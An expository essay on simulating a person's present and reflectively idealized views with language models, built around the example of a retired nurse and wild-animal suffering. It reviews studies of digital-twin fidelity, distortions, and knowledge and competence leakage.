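# Fidelity and Idealization in Simulating What a Person Would Conclude on Reflection

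## What it means to simulate a person's conclusion on reflection

A simulation of a person is any process that produces the answers that person would give. People simulate each other informally when they choose a present for a friend or guess how a parent would have voted. Researchers have recently begun to do it with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The researchers give a model information about one individual and have it answer questions as that individual. Some want to test surveys or products on simulated people before trying them on real ones. Others want simulated people to deliberate about moral questions that living people have too little time to work through.

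A simulation can aim for the answer a person would give now, or the answer they would give after reflection, having learned more, thought for longer and perhaps reasoned better than they currently can. Fidelity is how closely a simulation's answers match those the actual person gives in the same conditions. Idealization is changing the simulated person's condition in ways thought to improve their judgment.

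Suppose that Ana, a retired nurse, believes wild nature should be left alone. When someone asks her whether people should one day reduce the suffering of wild animals, she says no, because nature manages well enough and people make a mess when they meddle. A simulation of Ana as she is now should give the same answer, and we can check whether it does by asking her. It is harder to check a simulation of what she would say after long reflection, because she has not done that reflecting.

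Simulations of modest amounts of reflection can be compared with real people's reflection. In a deliberative poll, citizens answer a set of questions, receive balanced information, discuss it with one another and answer again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests language models against a poll of this kind. It distinguishes a descriptive standard for judging the result (whether the simulated discussion goes the way real discussions go) from a normative one (whether it is balanced, inclusive and responsive to reasons). Both standards can be applied to a weekend's worth of reflection, but the descriptive one can't be applied to reflection that no living person could carry out, because there are no real discussions to compare with.

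Most existing work simulates the answer people would give now. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that studies of language models as political representatives usually score them against survey responses, which treats them as delegates, who act as the people they represent would. The paper argues for also studying models as trustees, who act in people's best interests even when people currently prefer something else.

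One reason to look beyond the answer a person actually gives is that it can rest on a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without a diamond. Most people would say without hesitation that Fred "really" wants box B. They have then already run a small simulation of a better-informed Fred, but they don't notice because he is so similar to the real one.

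### Knowledge, time and reasoning ability

Proposals for idealizing a person differ a good deal in what they add. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, mentions full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, argument between representatives of different outlooks, the removal of biases, and any amount of intelligence, willpower and empathy. Much of this comes down to more knowledge, more time or better reasoning. (Some proposals also take away desires the person would rather not have, which is a further kind of change.)

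The case for idealizing a person's views is stronger when the question concerns values that are meant to last. A hasty answer about the future of wild nature could bind people for centuries, whereas a hasty answer about dinner affects only one meal. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) similarly argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems that take over high-stakes decisions should keep revising their priorities in response to moral argument, which would be much better than locking in the values people hold today.

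Knowledge is the easiest addition to justify. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Ana's "no" may rest on a similar mistake. Suppose she pictures wild animals as mostly healthy adults, and then learns that in many species most of the young die soon after birth or hatching, from hunger, cold, disease or predators. She might now say that if people could prevent some of this without wrecking anything else, they should. Her values seem not to have changed. But if Ana thinks people have no business managing wild nature, however the animals fare, the same facts wouldn't change her answer. A simulation therefore has to capture what her "no" depends on as well as the "no" itself.

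A simulation can also give Ana the same fact in different ways. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Denny, knows that donating $10,000 would save several lives but still leans towards buying a grand piano. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would want to donate. Similarly, Ana could read a table of mortality rates or watch an hour of film of a fawn starving. Both would inform her, but the film may well move her more. Whoever sets up the simulation has to choose between them, and can't tell from the facts about fawns which choice is right.

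Time, by contrast, lets a person compare convictions that they have never had to consider together. As a nurse, Ana never asked whether a patient's pain had a natural cause before relieving it. After a few months with the question, she may notice that she believes suffering calls for help whoever suffers, that wild animals suffer, and that people should leave wild animals alone. To resolve the tension, she might give up the last belief. She might equally decide that a nurse has a duty to patients because they have come for care, which wild animals have not. Either conclusion would be recognisably Ana's, and she probably would not have reached either in a single afternoon.

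*Digital People FAQ* imagines a detailed computer simulation of a specific person that, like other software, can run at different speeds, so the simulated person could reflect for a year in less than a year of real time. But their values might change during that year. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*, a LessWrong forum post, one reader says their own values have changed over the past ten years, so a much faster copy would soon diverge from them. The reply is that people usually endorse how their values have changed. A fair answer is that the person endorsing the change already has the new values, so the endorsement is mostly a matter of valuing what one now values. If an older Ana approves of how she has changed, that is some evidence that nothing went wrong, but she would also approve if her values had simply drifted.

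Better reasoning helps where facts and patience are not enough. If people saved most fawns, the deer might multiply, strip the forest and starve in larger numbers. To judge any plan, Ana would have to follow several such chains of consequences at once. She would also have to spot contradictions that ordinary people happily live with. Francene, an example from Carlsmith, prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap one holiday ticket for another. If she reasoned better, she would notice that her preferences are circular and revise them.

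Yudkowsky groups extra time and extra ability under one phrase, "thought faster", and says the grouping is arbitrary. His example is someone who designs an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but would have found a much simpler one after another week of thought. The distinction matters for Ana because extra time leaves her mind as it is, while extra ability replaces part of it. The more it replaces, the less obvious it is that the conclusions are hers.

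Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and that someone wants to know how Fred would have an AI programmed. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer. The different people he might become would give different answers, and all of them would have rejected many of the beliefs he grew up with. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of these future Freds.

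Carlsmith takes the same worry to its extreme. He argues that a being with anything like full information would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe favours a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that the original Joe has no concept for. When Joe leans towards a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Carlsmith notes that the same procedure could start from an ant and end in a god, and few people would trust that god's account of what the ant valued.

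Ana's answers change as she is idealized further. With a few facts corrected, she says that people should help where they safely can. After a year of thought, she has a considered view of when a duty to help arises, and she could explain it to her old self. With far greater powers of reasoning, she says that "leave alone" and "help" were the wrong alternatives, and she recommends remaking the living world in ways the present Ana has no words to describe. Hardly anyone will doubt that the first answer is Ana's, but many will doubt that the last one is. Some will have begun to doubt earlier, perhaps at the film of the fawn or at the point in her year of thought when she stopped sounding like a nurse.

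### An emulated Ana and a modelled Ana

How these additions enter the simulation depends on how someone builds it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It reserves "simulation" for models that match the outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. If "simulation" is used more broadly, for any process that yields a person's answers, then an emulation is a simulation that copies the workings of the person's brain.

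Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The model can't do this because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

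Nobody can emulate a person today, or anything close to one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded a whole brain, in any organism, at the level of single neurons and single spikes. Videos of a virtual fly playing a computer game spread in September 2026, after the release of a wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, responded that no one has uploaded a fly.

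The emulation is still a useful comparison for a language model because the two start with very different knowledge. An emulated Ana would start with what Ana knows. She could dress a wound but wouldn't know how many cod larvae survive their first month. To idealize her, someone would have to teach her, and she would learn as Ana learns, getting bored by some books and annoyed by others. A language model starts with far more knowledge of ecology and moral philosophy than Ana will ever have. To answer as she would now, it must act as if it lacked most of that knowledge.

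Models simulating a person do not fully exclude information that the person could not have. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call the effect of this information on the simulated answers knowledge leakage. They told models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organisations. When asked directly, the simulated people denied knowing them. But in a separate test with the same instruction, they rated real items with a good record about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The models' abilities also seem to affect the simulation. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that models cannot play characters who perform worse than the models themselves.

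This makes a reflective answer from a language model hard to interpret. Suppose the modelled Ana, told that she has now studied wild animals for a year, comes to support helping them. Perhaps the real Ana would have too, or perhaps the view was in the model from the start and the instruction merely elicited it. The model produced text describing the result of a year of study that never took place. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* raises a related problem with simulated groups, where opinions can shift for reasons other than the exchange between participants.

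### How a language model comes to answer as one person

People who build these simulations often call them digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a simulation built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. It adds that no set of inputs captures a person completely.

The simplest method is to put material about the person into the model's prompt, along with an instruction to imitate them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested several kinds of material about 1,052 American adults. The least detailed was a list of traits such as age, gender, race and political orientation, followed by a paragraph that each participant had written about themselves. The more detailed kinds were answers to long questionnaires and the transcript,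 averaging about 6,500 words, of a two-hour spoken interview. An AI interviewer asked participants for things like their life story and followed up on their answers. The researchers gave the model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) one or more of these materials, withheld the participant's answer to the question being predicted, and compared the model's prediction with that answer. Interviews and questionnaires together gave the most accurate predictions of social attitudes, but they did not improve predictions of choices in games played for money.

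Some people leave a much longer record. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one of the paper's authors using ten years of personal messages. During a conversation, the system searches the messages and passes what it finds to the model, a technique called retrieval.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on additional examples, which need not come from the person being simulated. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews, questionnaires and answers, so that it learned how people's accounts of their lives tend to relate to their opinions. They then applied it to participants it had not seen. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* combines a written card describing the person, a small trained add-on shared by everyone in the study, and a "steering vector", a set of numbers specific to the individual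 that adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. The choice of method affects which aspects of a person the model captures. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study in which fine-tuning better captured everyday chat style, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences.

Someone building a simulation of Ana might have an interview about her childhood and her years on the ward, a few hundred survey answers and a box of letters. This would be a good record by present standards, but it may contain nothing about wild animals. The model would then have to infer her "no" from what she says about hospitals, gardens and interfering relatives. The whole record also dates from before Ana has reflected, so to predict the answer she would reach after a year of thought, the model must simulate that reflection.

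## How faithfully language models imitate one person

If a simulation can't reproduce the answers Ana gives today, we have little reason to trust it on what she would say after a year of thought. Researchers have compared simulated and real answers for thousands of people, and some of their results seem to contradict each other. In one well-known study, simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. In another, the simulated and real answers were only weakly related. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies measured success differently.

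### Matching the average, the spread and the person

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels of fidelity. A simulation has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to each question matches the average human answer (the item mean). It has distributional fidelity if its answers also spread out around that average as human answers do. It has individual fidelity if each simulated person also differs from the average in the same way as the real person they represent.

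Suppose a survey asks four people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that humans should reduce the suffering of wild animals. Three simulations then answer the same question for them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Real answer | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Dan | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
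| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average error | | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Only simulation C has individual fidelity. Simulation A gets only the item mean right. Simulation B also gets the spread right, with two people against and two in favour, but it gives every answer to the wrong person. A pollster who only wanted to know how opinion divides could use B, but it would be no use to Ana because it has her supporting something she opposes.

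A common way to score a simulation is to divide its average error by the length of the scale (6 points here) and subtract the result from 100%. On that measure A gets a respectable 75%, even though it contains no information about anybody. B scores only 50%, even though it at least reflects how much people disagree.

Few studies have tested whether language models predict a person's answers better than the average answer to each question would. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that were favourable overall to simulating people with language models. Of these, 35 tested only whether models reproduced the average answer to each question, and 11 tested the spread of answers. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but all six averaged an error or agreement score, and none checked whether predicting the average answer for everyone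 would have done just as well.

### Two results that seem to conflict

The 85% comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the interview study described earlier. Its simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's backgrounds and attitudes. With the two-hour interview in its prompt, the model picked the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time. The participants, answering again two weeks later, repeated their first answer 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first number by the second gives 85%. Simulations given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same scale.

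Later versions of the study report different figures. *Synthetic Personalities* cites one that gives 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews plus questionnaires. In the current version, simulations based on both match the person's answers about 73% of the time. People match their own earlier answers 80% of the time, so the simulations' rate is a little over 90% of theirs.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less favorable result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) had released a public dataset for building digital twins, with answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions each. Peng, Gui and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and luxury goods, asked their digital twins the same questions, and compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes.

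For each outcome, they calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. It would be 1 if the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 if a twin's answer didn't help predict how its human's answer compared with other people's. The average was 0.197, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Accuracy, on the same measure as in the invented example, was 74.8% for twins given five hundred answers per person, 1.4 percentage points higher than the 73.4% for a model with no personal information. Twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

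Peng and colleagues mention that the same twins had seemed accurate in earlier tests, with an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation and added a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. The twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while the baseline reached 92.6%.

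So a figure like 85% can be correct whether or not the simulation captures much about the individual. The two teams also calculated their correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their simulation's answers across many questions. A model that predicts which statements most Americans accept and which they reject will do well on this for almost anyone. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared people's answers with their simulations' answers across people, so predicting the usual answer did not help.

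The interviews added about 14 points over demographic facts in the first version, and the current version contains a more direct test. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation, one of no particular person. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Those given interviews and questionnaires agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. On these survey questions, at least, the model was using what it had read about the individual.

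### The part of an answer that belongs to one person

To find out how much of the individual the simulations capture, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts:

- answer = item mean + deviation
- deviation = stable signal + noise
- stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

In the invented survey, Ana answered 2 on an item whose mean is 4, so her deviation is −2. Suppose that if she answered the question repeatedly over some weeks, without changing her mind, her answers would average 2.5. Then −1.5 of the deviation is stable, and the other −0.5 is noise, for example because she was tired or had just read something irritating. Suppose also that she tends to mark everything half a point lower than other people do. That habit accounts for −0.5, which is the person signal. The remaining −1 is the person-by-item signal, which reflects what Ana thinks about wild animals, the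 subject of this question.

The researchers measured how well language models predict deviations in four public datasets. They subtracted each question's mean from both the real and the predicted answers, correlated the remainders across all pairs of people and questions, and squared the correlation. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions account for. Besides Twin-2K-500 and the new studies by Peng and colleagues, they used SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, and four attitude questions from ANES, a survey of American voters in the 2016 election.

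| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Share of deviations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The studies define accuracy differently, so the two accuracy columns are only comparable within a row. In all four datasets the item mean was more accurate than the model, even though the model had a description of each person and the item mean is the same for everyone. The small shares in the last column are not due to chance, though, so the models had learned a little about the individuals. When the researchers randomly reassigned each person's predictions in the Peng studies to someone else, 10,000 times over, the share never rose above 0.04%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing.

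People's inconsistency explains only part of the model's failure to predict their deviations. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations was stable. The other 38.8% was noise, which no simulation can be expected to predict. A perfect simulation would therefore score about 61%, and the model scored about 5%.

Almost all of the stable part was specific to the question. Person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 points, and the general tendency to answer high or low for only 6.4. The model recovered about a third of that general tendency but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that signal. These opinions therefore exist and can be measured, most reliably by asking. But asking can't reveal Ana's answer to a question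 she has never considered, still less an answer she would give only after reflection.

### Better records, newer models and more training

A fuller description of the person helps slightly. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the share of deviations matched rose from 0.1% with an empty description to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of earlier survey answers. Asking the model to reason step by step did no better, and neither did GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Those models are no longer the strongest, so better results may be possible now. The current version of the study by Park and colleagues is a more up-to-date test because it uses a newer model, but it covers different questions.

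The record may also be part of the problem. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict each answer from the same records, along with other participants' answers to the question, which the language model did not have. It matched 9% of the deviations in the Peng studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500, two or three times as much as the language model but far below 61%. Hundreds of answers about personality, money and puzzles evidently leave out much of what people think about hiring algorithms.

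*Synthetic Personalities* reports a more favourable result, from a German household survey that has run for 41 years. The researchers built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the average in the Peng studies. More information kept improving the twins, though by less and less. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the record, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately tried new topics and newly designed studies. A twin is likely to do much better when the record covers related topics, so Ana's box of letters would be more useful if some of them were about animals.

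Fine-tuning on people's answers made individual prediction worse in the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after. In the Peng studies, the spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, the recovered signal fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. The model had moved from something like Simulation A towards something like Simulation B, reproducing more of the variation among people but predicting less accurately who would give which answer.

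The results from SocSci210 suggest that fine-tuning can nevertheless look successful when a model is tested on studies it was trained on. One fine-tuned model matched 7.6% of deviations in those studies and 0.7% in studies it had not seen. An ordinary model without this training matched 1.8% in the unseen studies. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did well, but they tested it on the same kinds of task they had trained it on. Simulating Ana's reflection requires a model that does well on questions unlike any she has answered.

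### How the simulated people differ from the real ones

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they simulated. The twins also relied on stereotypes. A full twin's answer typically differed by 13% of the scale from that of a twin built only from demographic facts, and by 25% from the real person's. A simulation of Ana may therefore answer mostly as a simulation of any retired woman with a nursing degree would.

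The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance (a bias in representation). Compared with the answers of the people they simulated, the twins' answers consistently showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfort with algorithms in hiring.

Finally, the twins were too rational. They tended to know the right answer where people did not, and they avoided some common errors of judgment. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of them as hyper-rational, almost all-knowing versions of people that might serve better as well-informed advisors than as copies. Such a twin is already partly idealized, which makes it harder to keep fidelity and idealization apart. Its builders did not choose the improvements, which come from the model's own knowledge and training.

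Richer material seems to reduce some of these distortions. When Park and colleagues measured similar ones, interviews and questionnaires together closed about half the gap between demographic simulations and real people on most measures. But they did not reduce the simulations' excess rationality. The researchers think this excess is why the simulations predicted choices in the money games no better than the average choice would have.

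### The case for simulated policy views

Averages over very different questions, such as policy views and ratings of luxury handbags, can hide the cases that matter. If the aim is to represent someone on public questions, the relevant test is how well the model predicts their policy views, and models do much better on these. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the person-by-item signal that the model recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variation in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task. People's views were about equally stable in both sets, so the model captured roughly a quarter of the question-specific signal on the policy questions and almost none on the others.

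Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer some further support in *TwinVoice*. They gave models a person's past messages (or a fictional character's history) and had them pick that person's real reply from four candidates. Models did relatively well when the answer depended on consistent opinions or word choice, and worst when it depended on memory or tone. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote of human judges.

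Peng and colleagues, however, found lower correlations than average in the political domain, most likely because the two sets of questions differ. Twin-2K-500 records a person's party and ideology, which predict much of their support for a familiar policy. They are less useful for predicting answers to questions such as how someone feels about people who donate to both parties, one of the political topics in the new studies.

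If that is right, the success on policy views is real but somewhat shallow, because the model may be predicting what people in Ana's party tend to think, and she usually agrees with them. Park and colleagues found that simulated attitudes follow ideology more closely than real ones do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in simulations given interviews and questionnaires, and 0.57 in simulations given only demographic facts. Real people depart from their political camp more often than their simulations do, and reflection is one thing that might lead them to do so. There is also hardly any party position on wild animals.

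### Imitating a person in conversation

All of this evidence comes from recorded answers, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these cover a deliberately narrow part of what it means to resemble a person. Questionnaire scores don't show whether a simulation could pass for someone in conversation with people who know them well, or keep doing so for months.

Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game tests imitation in conversation. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, a person the judge knows and an imitator, and then has to say which is which. The game sets a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges can't just ask about shared memories, such as a past birthday present. When all the players were human, the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance.

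The researchers then tested their system that imitates one of the paper's authors. In ten rounds, the system competed against one of the author's friends, who was also pretending to be him, and the judges took the system for the real author in seven. In twenty rounds, it competed against the author himself, and the judges chose the author in thirteen. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance. The results are still rather striking, given that the judges had known the author for between two and thirteen years, but they concern one man and short chats about elephants, trains and bombs.

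They also show little about his values. In the all-human games, people mostly judged by word choice, spelling and emoji, and by how diligent or outgoing a player seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. When the judges faced the system, several noticed that it overdid the author's habits, with too many emoji and the same greeting again and again. One became suspicious for a better reason. He had called the other player incompetent and got no reply, whereas the real author would have pushed back. (The system's instructions told it to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing.)

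*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* separates a person's manner from their judgment more directly. The researchers took 710 people who had talked to strangers by video and built a twin of each from that person's other calls. Pairs of twins then had the same first conversations as the real pairs, which gave some indication of how much the real pairs had liked each other. In a second test, the twins read the real conversations and rated the partner on their owners' behalf. Those ratings correlated with the owners' own at only about 0.23, and they identified which of the two people had liked the other more in 53 to 54% of pairs, which may be no better than guessing. Training the twins to sound more like their owners did not help, and in a second, exploratory round it made their conversations less informative. A simulation could therefore reproduce how Ana talks and still misjudge whom she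 would trust.

### What agreement shows about values and reasons

Even a simulation that gave all of Ana's present answers might give them for the wrong reasons. Her "no" could rest on an overly optimistic view of wild animals' lives or on a conviction that people shouldn't manage nature, and the simulation would get the same survey score whichever reason it used.

Park and colleagues found at least two ways their simulations arrived at correct answers. Sometimes the person had already given the answer in the interview, in response to a different question. Sometimes the model could infer it, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to say. The inference about the student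 concerns her circumstances, not her attitudes. The General Social Survey includes questions about both, so overall agreement partly measures how well a model has worked out the facts of someone's life.

Experiments come closer to testing reasons, because they change something and record how the answers respond. Park and colleagues ran five social science experiments on both the participants and their simulations. The simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones, but they exaggerated the size of the effects. With interviews and questionnaires, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the human one, and with only demographic facts it was 8.2 times as large. *Twin-2K-500* reports an experiment on the sunk-cost fallacy (sticking with something because you have already paid for it) in which the twins showed the opposite effect from the people.

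Getting the average response right would not be enough to simulate one person. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt twelve behavioural studies with digital twins and added a study of how members of one party think the other party sees them, where a person's own party should matter a great deal. The twins could reproduce average effects, but they gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. To simulate Ana's reflection, a model would have to get her own response right at every step, from the mortality figures to the objections of her friends. If the film of the starving fawn moves the simulated Ana five times as far as it would move the real one, the simulation's answer will soon differ from hers, even if it began with exactly her answer.

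## How the model's own knowledge and habits enter the simulation

Many errors in a simulation of Ana are systematic because they come from the language model, so they don't cancel out over many questions as random errors partly would. The model has read far more than Ana, reasons better than she does on many problems, and has been trained to be a helpful assistant. All of this can affect the simulated answers even when the goal is to simulate Ana as she is. The overly rational twins that Peng and colleagues found are one example.

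### Ratings of things a person has never heard of

Suppose a simulated Ana rates a food supplement that the real Ana doesn't know. There is no correct rating to compare hers with, so we can't tell from her rating whether the model's own knowledge of the supplement affected it. Asking the simulated Ana whether she knows the supplement doesn't help much, because the same model produces that answer.

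To measure knowledge leakage, Lee and colleagues paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar kind of name. They paired the supplement psyllium husk, for example, with "Psyllyer humb". No model can have learned any facts about the invented item. A model playing someone who has never heard of either should give both about the same rating.

The researchers collected obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, and noted whether each had a good or bad documented record. They generated 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 because at least one of the study's models claimed to recognise them. They ended up with 178 pairs, 88 for real items with a good record and 90 for real items with a bad one. Five models then rated the items on seven-point scales while playing people who knew little about the field. In the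 main condition, the prompt also said that the person had never heard of the item.

The simulated people denied knowing the items but still rated real ones with a good record an average of 0.32 points above their twins. The denials come from a separate test of 24 real items on two of the models, where none of the 96 answers from either model claimed to know the item. The rating gap appeared in all five models and for 72 of the 88 items, but it is small compared with the 2.8 points or more that separated good items from bad ones when the models played experts who could use their knowledge. The instruction seems to have suppressed most, but not all, of what the models knew.

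The overall average hid leakage for items with a bad record. These items scored about the same as their twins because opposite effects offset each other, as the results for household chemicals and brands show.

| | Good items minus twins | Bad items minus twins | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |

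If a real name merely seems familiar, the ratings of good and bad items should shift in the same direction from those of invented items. Half the sum of the two gaps between real and invented items measures that shift. If the model uses facts about the items, good ones should be rated higher and bad ones lower, and half the difference between the gaps measures that effect. Both measures assume that familiarity affects the two groups equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. For household chemicals, the familiarity effect is (0.285 − 0.565)/2 = −0.140 and the effect of facts is (0.285 + 0.565)/2 = +0.425, so the facts seem to matter more. When asked how safe each product is at home, the simulated people rated hazardous chemicals as less safe than invented ones, although they had supposedly heard of neither. When asked how likely they were to buy from a company, they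 preferred real companies to invented ones even when the real company had a bad record.

The study's main weakness is that no real people rated the items. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still guess from the word "husk" that it comes from a plant, but "humb" gives no such clue. Lee and colleagues accept that part of the gap may come from the form of the names. They also can't say how far the ratings are from those of real people who know nothing about the items. The study does show that a simulated person's denial of knowledge is weak evidence that the model has set its own knowledge aside. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that giving models personas changed how they described themselves without a matching change in how they behaved.

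Ana pictures wild animals as mostly healthy adults. A prompt can include this belief, and the simulated Ana will repeat it if asked, but death rates in the model's training data may still influence her view on helping wild animals. The answer she gives before being told the facts would then already partly reflect them, and comparing it with her later answer would misrepresent how the facts changed her view.

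### Abilities a person should lack

Models also have trouble suppressing their own skills. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated schoolchildren that teachers practise on. Each child's profile lists what they know and the mistakes they must keep making. The researchers use the term "competence leakage" for abilities a child shows beyond this profile.

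Researchers examined 130 conversations in which human annotators had found at least one break with the simulated child's profile. Depending on the lesson, between 37% and 67% of the breaks involved knowledge or methods the child should not have had. In another 8% to 12%, the child noticed their own misconception or learned from the conversation when the profile required them not to. Because the sample included only conversations with breaks, these figures show the direction of the errors but not how common they are.

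The researchers then recreated some of the situations to see whether the errors would recur. With the model that had originally played the children, the errors recurred in 62% of subtraction cases when the teacher's question stood alone, and in 70% to 90% when it came with a conversation. In a science lesson, they recurred in 22% of cases with the question alone and in 33% to 47% with a conversation. More capable models generally made fewer of these errors. Having a model reason for longer did not reliably help, and in conversations it made the errors slightly more common.

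Reasoning can still help a model use what it has been told about someone. In *Synthetic Personalities*, twins that reasoned before answering were better at reproducing who scored higher than whom, though their answers were no closer to the real ones on average. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding, because using a record and holding back an ability are different tasks.

A child who notices their own misconception is the more worrying case for a simulation of reflection, because much of Ana's year of thought is spent noticing conflicts among her beliefs. A simulated Ana might see a conflict immediately and resolve it with an argument the real Ana would never have found.

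### Base models and assistants

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written by a huge number of people. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, give helpful answers and reason correctly. Most simulations use models that have been through both stages.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models are better suited to the job. They think of a base model as a mixture of speakers:

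p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's character and state of mind. The formula averages what every speaker who might have produced the conversation would say next, weighting each speaker by how well they fit it. A sample of Ana's words narrows the range of likely speakers. Instruction-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, largely replaces this range with one consistent assistant, which can play Ana on request.

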